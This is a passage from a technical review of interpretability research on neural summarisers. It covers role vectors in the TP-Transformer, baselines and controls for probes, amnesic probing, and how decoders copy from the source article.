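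The main evidence that roles specialise in syntax is the contrast within the role vector, where probes score 56.0 for part of speech and 42.2 for entity type at layer 6. This contrast can't be interpreted without baselines. If guessing scored 15 for part of speech and 50 for entity type, as in the earlier illustration, the specialisation would be striking, because 56.0 would be far above guessing and 42.2 would be below it. (A probe can score below guessing if it can decline to answer when every label seems unlikely, as the probes of Tenney and colleagues can.) But if the most common entity type covered only 15% of names, the roles would contain a good deal of information about both part of speech and entity type.

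Even with these baselines, the contrast could come from compression alone. Reducing a vector of 512 numbers to eight choices throws away most of its detail. Broad differences, such as the one between nouns and verbs, are more likely to survive this than the difference between a person and a company, however the choices are made. A useful control would be to replace the learned scoring weights with random ones and probe the resulting roles. If they showed the same contrast, compression would explain it, and the model would not have learned to put grammar in its roles.

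Looking at the roles directly, as Schlag and colleagues did with numerators and denominators, would also help. If one head used the same role before nearly every past-tense verb, whatever the verb, that would be better evidence than an F1 score of 56.

### Are the summaries better?

The new design improves ROUGE scores on some datasets. The table gives ROUGE-1 on the test sets with a beam of four. "Free roles" is the earlier design by Schlag and colleagues, which doesn't choose roles from a list.

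| Dataset | Ordinary Transformer | Free roles | Roles from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 34.46 | 32.01 | 35.84 |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 35.91 | 30.13 | 36.70 |
| Scientific papers | 38.01 | 34.68 | 38.36 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 41.22 | 40.68 | 41.01 |

The largest gain, 1.38 points, is on XSum, and there is none on CNN/Daily Mail. Jiang and colleagues point out that CNN/Daily Mail summaries copy the most from the article, and argue that separate roles help when a model has to combine scattered facts into a new sentence. The results fit that explanation, but they come from only four datasets, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary when the same model is trained again.

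The TP-Transformer has 6% more parameters than the ordinary model. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since the model with free roles is even larger and does worst on every dataset. But a slightly larger ordinary Transformer would have been a fairer comparison. The poor results with free roles also don't prove that the list explains the gain, because the two designs differ in other ways, such as whether the role comes from the filler or from the layer's input.

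Three judges compared the two models' summaries of 120 XSum articles, and the majority decided each case. The TP-Transformer won on grammar in 47 cases and the ordinary Transformer in 39, with 34 ties or disagreements. The paper calls this significantly better, but a sign test on the 86 decided cases gives a p-value of about 0.45, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would have taken about 53 wins to 33.

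The other judgements on XSum are closer still. The TP-Transformer won 52 to 48 overall, the two tied at 48 on coherence, and the ordinary model won 50 to 47 on covering the important facts. On WikiHow, the TP-Transformer won 59 to 43 overall (p-value about 0.14).

In one of the two published XSum examples, the ordinary model's sentence was grammatical but the TP-Transformer's was not. The article was about patrol boats that will protect two aircraft carriers, and the TP-Transformer wrote of "a new Royal Navy aircraft carriers to be built in Portsmouth". Both models were factually wrong, because the carriers were not going to be built in Portsmouth or patrol its harbour.

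The evidence that role vectors improve ROUGE scores on XSum is reasonable, but the evidence that they improve grammar is weak. Neither improvement would show that the role vectors had separated grammar from content, because multiplying two learned vectors gives a network new ways to combine information, whatever the vectors represent.

### A summariser that writes its own parse

Researchers have also built grammar into summarisers explicitly. *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Zhao and Liu, 2018) uses a parse of the source sentence to help the model decide which words to copy. *Joint Parsing and Generation for Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Lebanoff and colleagues, 2019) makes the summariser parse its own sentence while writing it.

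Their model has three operations. GEN writes a word and puts it on a stack, a list in which only the last items are available. REDUCE-L makes the second-to-last item depend on the last one, and REDUCE-R makes the last item depend on the one before it. Both REDUCE operations then remove the dependent item and leave its head on the stack. This is how the model would produce the earlier example sentence.

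| Step | Operation | Link added | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEN(Officers) | | root, Officers |
| 2 | GEN(in) | | root, Officers, in |
| 3 | GEN(Lisbon) | | root, Officers, in, Lisbon |
| 4 | REDUCE-L | "in" depends on "Lisbon" | root, Officers, Lisbon |
| 5 | REDUCE-R | "Lisbon" depends on "Officers" | root, Officers |
| 6 | GEN(arrested) | | root, Officers, arrested |
| 7 | REDUCE-L | "Officers" depends on "arrested" | root, arrested |
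| 8 | GEN(a) | | root, arrested, a |
| 9 | GEN(pilot) | | root, arrested, a, pilot |
| 10 | REDUCE-L | "a" depends on "pilot" | root, arrested, pilot |
| 11 | REDUCE-R | "pilot" depends on "arrested" | root, arrested |
| 12 | REDUCE-R | "arrested" depends on the root | root |

The links have no labels, so the model records that "pilot" depends on "arrested" but not that it is the object. At each step, the model gives a probability to the operation and, if the operation is GEN, to the word:

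P(step) = P(operation) × P(word), with the second factor only for GEN

One recurrent network encodes the words and another encodes the partial trees. The model uses both to predict the next word, so the parse influences the prediction by design. For the TP-Transformer, researchers would first need to test whether the roles represent grammar at all.

Even this model writes a word before specifying its grammar. It adds the link between "Officers" and "arrested" at step 7, after both words exist. But step 5 already limits what can come next. It removes "Lisbon" from the stack, so no later word can depend on it, which rules out some continuations. A researcher can read this from the list of operations without training a probe.

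The parse appears to help. On a standard dataset of news headlines, removing the network that tracks the trees lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.6 to 35.2. Separately, five judges ranked four versions of each of 100 sentences for grammar, including one version written by a person. The full model ranked in the top two 55% of the time, compared with 32% without the tree network and 24% for a widely used summariser that can copy words from the source. These differences were statistically significant, unlike the TP-Transformer's lead on grammar. However, the judged sentences came from a task of merging a few short sentences into one, which is much easier than summarising a BBC article. Song and colleagues also used recurrent networks throughout, so their results don't show how much a Transformer would gain.

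### Later work on roles

In *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (Soulos, Rao and colleagues, 2022), many of the same researchers tested the TP-Transformer on translation from English into Turkish and Inuktitut, languages that build long words out of many parts. They also tested a method that splits words into meaningful parts, and concluded that such structural methods help a Transformer do better with small amounts of data.

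*Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes another design, which derives the keys and values of the decoder's attention from separate variables and aims to send syntax to one and meaning to the other. Neither variable is computed from the other, so each could in principle hold information that the other lacks, which the TP-Transformer's roles can't do.

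More recent studies look for a division in models that were not designed to have one. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) divides the vectors of Pythia 410M, a small language model, into a syntactic and a semantic part, then tests how often each part can be used to find a sentence with the same syntax or the same meaning. The separation was far from complete when every neuron had to belong entirely to one part. The semantic part found the syntactic match about two-thirds as often as the syntactic part did, and the syntactic part did 84% as well as the semantic part at finding matches in meaning. The study also tries divisions that cut across neurons, and reports strong evidence that syntax and semantics are separable.

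Jiang and colleagues had doubted that ordinary networks would learn tensor product representations from real language. They expected this only in simple tasks where the training data made the structure obvious. Two of them, Soulos and Smolensky, have since helped to produce evidence against this view. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took vectors from ordinary language models and fitted a formula to them:

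vector ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers specify which fillers and roles a text contains, and the fitting procedure finds the vectors for them. To test the fit, they replace the model's real vectors with the formula's output and check whether the model still produces the correct sentence or answer.

In seven language models, researchers fitted a formula based on word roles to the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order, such as "second from the left and fourth from the right", worked much better than roles based on grammatical position. So where a role structure emerged without special design, it mostly recorded word order. But when the researchers gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones, roles based on grammatical position worked best. The model answered almost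 as accurately with the formula's vectors as with its own.

McCoy and colleagues also tested separation in a way the summarisation study did not. They left certain combinations out when fitting the formula, so that a word might appear as an object but never as a subject. The formula still produced usable vectors for many of the missing combinations, which would be hard to explain if the model stored "scientist as subject" as a single unit unrelated to "scientist as object". Similarly, Zhang and McCoy used one fitted formula to calculate linear probes for the subject, the verb and the object. These did about as well as probes trained separately for each, so the same vector for "actor" apparently serves in more than one position.

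McCoy and colleagues could also edit the roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS-20b then answered as if the economists had been polite. Such edits, which changed the vectors of many tokens, succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives. When the researchers changed only the word's own vectors, replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving one to a new position worked much less often. Information about structure was spread across the sentence, whereas the TP-Transformer assigns each token its own role.

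All these experiments concern text the model has already read. They make it more plausible that a Transformer can represent a word separately from its position, but they don't test whether a decoder does the same for the word it is about to choose.

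## Do high probe scores show that the model is making a grammatical decision?

Jiang and colleagues interpreted their rising probe scores as a sign of a gradual decision about the next word's part of speech. That interpretation contains three claims, and a probe score provides direct evidence about only the first.

| Claim | Meaning for decoder state 4 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The state contains information about the coming word's class | A probe that beats suitable baselines |
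| Use | The model relies on this information when it produces the word | A change to the information that changes the word |
| Order | The model settles the class before the word | A layer where the class is settled and the word is still open, and on which later layers depend |

High probe scores show that the decoder's states contain information about the next word's grammatical class, but the model may not use that information. Even if it does, it can select the word without first deciding on a class.

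### Did the probe learn the labels by itself?

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Pilot" might always count as a preposition and "arrested" as a plural noun. A model has no reason to encode such tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The resulting measure, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

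These are their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and more than 21 on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict any label that depends on the word.

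*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags isolate the probe's own contribution. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although another test suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair, because a vector that contains the word's identity already contains everything that determines the random tag.

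Decoders need a different control because the probe predicts the tag of a word the decoder has not yet read. In the earlier example, three past-tense verbs share 50% of the probability after "Officers in Lisbon", while "are" has 26%. If the next word is sampled, the best guess for its real tag is past-tense verb, which is right half the time. If each word were given a random tag instead, the three past-tense verbs would probably have three different tags. The best guess would then be the tag of "are", which is right about 26% of the time. This gap in accuracy would make the probe look selective even if it had memorised a great deal.

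It would be better to attach the random tag to the word just read, which Chen and colleagues could recover at every layer of a translation decoder. High accuracy on those tags would show that the probe can memorise a label for each previous word. Such a probe could predict many real tags just by learning which tags usually follow "in" or "a".

### How much effort does the probe need?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurate the probe becomes. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, she sends the first 0.1% of the tags without using the vectors. Both of them then train the same probe on these tags, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next portion.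 They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next portion | probe trained on all earlier portions)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first portion and K is the number of possible tags. A tag to which the probe gave a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one at 99% costs about 0.014 bits. The total is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

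On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer description length, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed less than accuracy when they varied the probe's size.

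For a decoder, the description length includes the real uncertainty about the next word, such as the 1.49 bits in the 50/30/20 example, no matter how clearly the state encodes the probabilities. Layers can still be compared because the same minimum applies to all of them.

### What does the state add to the words already written?

The usual way to account for a baseline is to subtract its score from the probe's, but this can hide information that the vector contains. Suppose a vector records only the cases in which a word has an unusual tag. A probe using only that vector would score lower than a list of each word's most common tag, so the difference would be negative, even though the vector contains exactly the information missing from the list.

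Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline B joined to the model's vector φ, and the other receives B joined to a row of zeros:

added information = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

They tested this on ELMo, with context-free word vectors as the baseline. The advantage for coarse parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information that was not available from the word alone also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

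For a summariser, B should represent the words already written. It could come from a small language model trained on summaries without their articles. Any improvement from adding the decoder state would then be due to the article or to better use of the earlier words.

The decoder computes its state from the article and the earlier words, so strictly speaking the state can't add any information to them. Hewitt and colleagues answer this objection with the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. Their method measures the information that a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can use. In a probing study, saying that information is "present" in a state always means that such a reader can use it.

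### The model's own forecast

A decoder offers another baseline that needs no access to its internal vectors. It already assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a researcher can add these up by tag:

P(tag) = Σ over words v of P(v) × P(tag | v)

The last factor allows for ambiguous words. Suppose "arrested", "detained" and "seized" in such positions are past-tense verbs (VBD) 90% of the time and participles (VBN) 10% of the time. "Are" and "have" are present-tense verbs (VBP).

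| Next word | Probability | VBD | VBN | VBP | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrested | 20% | 18.0 | 2.0 | | |
| detained | 18% | 16.2 | 1.8 | | |
| seized | 12% | 10.8 | 1.2 | | |
| are | 26% | | | 26.0 | |
| have | 4% | | | 4.0 | |
| all others | 20% | | | | 20.0 |
| Total | 100% | 45.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

If a probe of decoder state 4 also predicts VBD with 45% probability, it has found only what the output already shows. A probe that does worse has missed information that the model passes on to its output. Probing could still show where the forecast arises. For example, a probe of layer 2 that matched the output's 45% would show that the forecast was available four layers before the end.

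The decoder's final state, y, contains hardly any information that is not in the full set of output probabilities. The difference between the log probabilities of two tokens v and w is (e_v − e_w) · y, where e_v and e_w are their vectors in the token table. A vocabulary of 32,128 tokens gives thousands of such equations for 512 unknown numbers, so y can normally be calculated from the probabilities. If a probe of y outperforms the summed probabilities, the likely reason is that summing is a poor way to read the output, perhaps because the model is overconfident.

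The right baseline also depends on how the words were chosen. The sum is suitable for human-written or sampled words, but for greedy decoding the baseline should be the most frequent tag of the most probable word, here "are". If Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, this baseline would probably have beaten their probe at the top layer, since a word's most frequent tag was right about 90% of the time in Belinkov and colleagues' English data.

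Recent work on other properties shows how much this baseline can matter. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The model answered yes in all 1,200 trials, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one in 96% of pairs, so the model's internal states appeared to contain information about validity that was missing from its answers.

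But most of that knowledge was already in the output. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" ordered 89% of the pairs correctly. The model scored "yes" too high every time, and correcting this with a single constant raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version, the probe's lead over the score difference shrank from 7.6 points to 0.8.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) probes for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe scored 0.16 higher than a classifier that read the model's written reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.03 higher than a baseline fitted to the uncertainty of the model's output, a difference well within the margin of error. A study that compared the probe only with the classifier would have reported a large advantage.

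Hidden states sometimes contain grammatical information that a model's probabilities don't show. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On tests made by people, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did. It also worked on other languages, scoring 0.83 on Swedish with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.66 for the probabilities.

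The next word's tag is a property of the output itself, whereas the grammaticality of a finished sentence is only one of several things that affect the sentence's probability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. If a model makes a choice, such as refusing to answer, its late states must encode that choice, but they need not encode whether an answer is true. A greedy decoder's last state must likewise encode its choice of word, so finding the word's tag there is weak evidence of a separate grammatical decision.

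### Predicting the state from the grammar

A probe may succeed on tags only because the state encodes particular words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this problem by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's vector from a list of known properties. They measure the share of the variation it fails to explain:

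unexplained variance = 1 − R²

They then left out one group of properties at a time. If the error rises without the syntactic properties, even though the word's meaning and form are still included, the syntactic properties explain something about the vector that meaning and form do not. They applied this method to BERT and to models of speech, and found that syntactic and lexical properties contributed independently.

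The method also measures different properties on the same scale. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which property shapes the vectors more. Likewise, the summariser's scores for dependency labels and parts of speech do not show which of the two shapes its vectors more.

For a decoder, the regression could include the word just read, the next word and the next word's tag. If leaving out the tag increased the error, the state would contain information about the next word's class beyond which word it is. Shen and colleagues point out that their method is still observational, so it can't show whether the model uses that information.

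### Information that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes only what its task requires. They trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only the 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help the model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

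They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones. These are the probe accuracies for a network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probe scores were nearly the same whether or not the property was useful for the task. The probe could not have achieved these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test set did not appear in its training set.

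Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting from random word vectors reduced the tense score from 82.5 to 61.4 and the subject-number score from 76.5 to 67.7, both still above 50. Ravichander and colleagues found in artificial data that networks could encode a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

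These results apply only partly to a summariser. Jiang and colleagues trained their summariser from scratch, and information about the next word's class is useful for its task, whereas tense was not useful for the task in the past-tense data. The warning is more relevant to dependency labels and semantic roles, since a decoder could encode that "pilot" will be the object of "arrested" without using that fact to produce "pilot".

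### Removing the part of speech

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and observe the effect. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. In their most relevant experiment, they masked each word, so BERT had to predict it from the context. This resembles a decoder's task, except that BERT also sees the words that follow.

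They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w, the new vector is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

The classifier can then no longer distinguish the cases, but another one may still detect the property using a different direction. They therefore repeated the procedure until a new classifier scored at most one point higher than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

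| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Entity type | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

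Removing the coarse part of speech from BERT's vectors lowered word accuracy by 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 2. The start of a phrase was about as easy to read from the vectors, but removing it had almost no effect on accuracy. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the output layer uses the property. The result for dependency labels is uninformative, because the procedure removed so many directions that random removal lowered accuracy just as much.

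The effect also varied greatly between word classes. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 46.7% to 35.0% for verbs and from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. BERT replaced "a" with "final" and "and" with "rotate". There are only a few determiners, so knowing that a word is one leaves few candidates. In "arrested a pilot", one would expect the prediction of "a" to be affected most.

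Elazar and colleagues also tested whether they had removed only the intended property. They gave the true label back to the model, retrained the output layer, and took a return to the original accuracy as a sign that they had. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. But this test is too easy to pass when the word is hidden, because the word's true tag gives BERT a hint it did not have before. They may also have removed other information that tends to occur with the tag, and they left any information that a linear classifier can't find.

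### Changing the subject's number

A more specific test is to change one grammatical feature and check the word that depends on it. After "Officers in Lisbon", the decoder should write "are" rather than "is", so it has to keep track of the plural subject even though the nearest noun is singular.

Belinkov describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) on a recurrent language model. They trained a probe to predict the subject's number from the model's vectors, then used the probe's error to adjust those vectors while the model was reading. Performance on ordinary text changed little, but the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement. The researchers concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses.

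This does not contradict the amnesic results. Some properties that a probe can read affect the next word and others don't, so researchers have to test each one. A model can also use information that probes miss. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding certain vectors steered the model's output even though two kinds of lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to read the answer.

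### The case for probes

Defenders of probing can accept most of this. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a model's vectors are hard to support, but that better controls and measures allow relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Jiang and colleagues make this kind of relative claim when they compare layers.

There is also some evidence that easily extracted properties tend to matter to a model's predictions. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more consistent a model's predictions were with it. Probing was also a necessary first step for both interventions described here, which used a probe to find the directions to change.

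The case that the model uses information about the next word's part of speech is stronger than these general arguments suggest. Word classes help the decoder separate likely words from unlikely ones, so the output layer probably uses them. The more doubtful part of Jiang and colleagues' interpretation is that the model chooses a class before it chooses a word.

### Does the class come before the word?

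A decoder scores individual words, so it has no separate step for choosing a class. In the example, a system that chose the class first would pick past tense, which has a probability of 50%, and then "arrested", the most likely past-tense verb. Greedy decoding instead picks "are", a present-tense verb, because it is the most likely single word.

"Settling the class first" can therefore only mean that an earlier layer has already made the words of other classes very unlikely. The uncertainty about the next word can be divided into two parts:

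H(word) = H(class) + H(word | class)

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the outcome. If each word has one class and all the other words are treated as a single outcome, the total in the example is 2.4 bits, with 1.5 for the class and 0.9 for the word within its class. So the class is still undecided at the last layer. If a layer had settled the class but not the word, the bits for the class would be close to zero there and the bits for the word within it would still be large.

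Even that pattern could arise without a grammatical decision. Suppose a middle layer has narrowed the choice to "arrested", "detained" and "seized" because they all fit the article. A probe could then predict a past-tense verb even though the layer has only a rough forecast of the word. A useful control would also group the vocabulary by topic, perhaps putting "arrested", "arrest" and "police" together, with groups as large and as common as the word classes. If uncertainty about word class fell several layers before uncertainty about topic, that would suggest grammar comes first.

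The later layers must also depend on the early information. *Amnesic Probing* offers some evidence of this for hidden words in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from the second layer, probes of the later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class, so the later layers could hardly rebuild the information. Removing it damaged word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the class accurately only towards the last layers. The information therefore does not necessarily matter most in the layer with the best probe score.

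*Where's the Plan?* uses probes of future words to look for what it calls "planning-compatible" representations. The term is suitably cautious, because such a representation could be part of a plan, but only an intervention can show that it is.

### An experiment on a summariser

The same methods could test all three claims on a summariser such as Jiang and colleagues', by swapping the predicted class in a decoder state and measuring the effect on the next word.

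1. Let the model summarise articles that it has not seen in training, and train a linear probe at each layer to distinguish past-tense from present-tense verbs as the next word.
2. At the fourth step of "Officers in Lisbon", take the state s at one layer and move it to the other side of the probe's boundary: s′ = s − 2((w · s + b) / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the probabilities of the next word before and after.
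4. Repeat this with random directions, moving the state by the same distance.

The swap differs from removal only in the factor of two and the probe's constant b. Removal places the state on the boundary, while the swap reflects it to the opposite side. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and s = (2, 1), the probe's score is 10. The swap changes the state to (−0.4, −2.2), which scores −10.

If the model uses the class, "arrested", "detained" and "seized" should become less likely, and "are", "have" and "arrest" more likely. Words that don't fit the article, such as "banana", should hardly change. If they became likely too, the swap would have changed more than the class. If nothing changed, the researcher would have to probe the later layers, which might have restored the original class from the article and the earlier words.

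Adding a vector to the decoder's state would be most informative in the lower layers. After the last feed-forward step and normalisation, adding a vector Δ to the final state changes the score of each word v by e_v · Δ, where e_v is the word's vector in the token table. One can calculate this effect directly, so an experiment there would reveal little more.

Researchers could also use patching, which means copying a whole state from one run of the model into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies states from runs in which a model reasons step by step into runs in which it answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states led to the right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching doesn't depend on a probe having found the right direction. But a state copied from another summary would carry over that summary's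 topic as well as its grammar, so a swap is better for testing the class alone.

To test whether the model chooses the class before the word, the researcher would need a second swap, between two words of the same class, such as "arrested" and "detained". If the class comes first, there should be a layer at which swapping the class changes the output but swapping the two words doesn't, because later layers still choose between them. At higher layers, both swaps should change the output. If both first changed the output at the same layer, the decoder would seem to choose the class and the word together.

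## How does the source document shape the next word of a summary?

Before a summariser writes "Lisbon", a probe may be able to read from decoder state 3 that a location is coming. The decoder could be copying "Lisbon" from the article, inferring it from a phrase like "the Portuguese capital", or supplying it from memory. All three count as successes in Jiang and colleagues' entity-type scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to trace how the decoder uses the article or remove the article.

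### A decoder with a copying switch

One older design makes the difference between copying and writing easy to observe. The pointer-generator, a recurrent summariser from 2017, computes two probability distributions at every step, one over its vocabulary and one over the words of the article. A switch between 0 and 1, called p_gen, mixes them:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

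Suppose p_gen is 0.2, and "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.01 in the vocabulary distribution and 0.70 in the copying distribution. Its total probability is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.562, nearly all of it from copying. Before producing each word, the network calculates p_gen from the decoder's state, the word just read and the attended part of the article.

Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, recorded the switch's value for every word that two such models wrote. It averaged 0.204 in the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, which mostly copies, and 0.828 in the one trained on XSum, which mostly generates its own words but copies names and quotations.

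They then tested how well a linear formula could predict p_gen from the grammar of the finished summary. The table gives the share of the variation that each set of properties explains by itself.

| Properties | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of the word | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| Place in the parse tree | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The CNN/Daily Mail model tended to copy currency symbols and proper nouns, and to generate punctuation and words such as "where" and "when". It was also more likely to generate a word at the start of a phrase or clause than inside one. The network computes the switch before it chooses the word, so a strong link between the switch and the word's class shows, without a separate probe, that the switch's inputs already contain some information about that class.

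However, much of the link may come from sentence-final punctuation, which makes up only 5% of the words but has an average p_gen of 0.915 and accounts for 92% of the cases above 0.95. Predicting that a sentence is about to end is easier than predicting whether a noun or a verb comes next.

A high p_gen doesn't guarantee new text, because the vocabulary distribution can give a high probability to the same word that copying would have produced. In the CNN/Daily Mail model's summaries, 52% of the five-token sequences that ended a sentence also occurred in the article, compared with 12% in the reference summaries.

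Wilber and colleagues raised the minimum value of the switch to test whether this model could paraphrase if it had to. In one example, about the footballer Raheem Sterling, a minimum of 0.75 changed "contract" to "deal" and "managed just six goals" to "scored just six premier league goals", but the next sentence gave him three goals instead of six. With copying turned off completely, the summary began with a Manchester United match unrelated to the article. Wilber and colleagues read only a few randomly chosen examples and don't give an error rate. In those examples, the model depended on copying to get its facts right.

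### Uncertainty as a sign of copying

BART and PEGASUS, two Transformer summarisers from around 2020, have no such switch. Both have an encoder and a decoder, and were trained on large collections of general text before they were trained on summaries. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) used the entropy, or uncertainty, of the models' next-word probabilities to look for copying.

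At each step, the researchers kept the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability was at least 95%, rescaled those probabilities to sum to one, and computed the entropy. They then checked whether the new word and the one before it occurred together in the article. The table gives the median entropies, with the number of equally likely words that would produce the same entropy in brackets.

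| Dataset | Word pair found in the article | New word pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.95 (2.6 words) | 2.27 (9.7 words) |
| XSum | 1.20 (3.3 words) | 1.75 (5.8 words) |

The models were more certain of the next word when they reproduced a word pair from the article. This difference was much larger on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, uncertainty was also concentrated at the beginning of sentences, and entropy fell below 2 after the first fifth of a sentence. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first chooses a sentence to copy and then mostly follows it. On XSum, entropy fell considerably only in the last fifth, so the model seems to keep choosing content through most of the sentence.

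Syntax also matters. Xu and colleagues counted the brackets between neighbouring words in a parse of each PEGASUS summary. A simplified parse of the earlier example is:

(S (NP (NP Officers) (PP in (NP Lisbon))) (VP arrested (NP a pilot)))

There are no brackets between "a" and "pilot", one between "arrested" and "a", and four between "Lisbon" and "arrested". Entropy tended to fall between words with no bracket between them and to rise at larger boundaries. In "16 felony counts", for example, all three words had an entropy below 0.1. Predicting the next word's part of speech with a probe is therefore probably hardest at the boundaries, where the decoder could begin several kinds of phrase.

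The decoder's attention to the article suggests how copying might work without a switch. When entropy was low, attention concentrated on places in the article that contained the word just written or the word about to be written. For example, after writing "felony", the decoder could find that word in the article and copy "counts" from the next position. Xu and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism because they measured attention without changing it.

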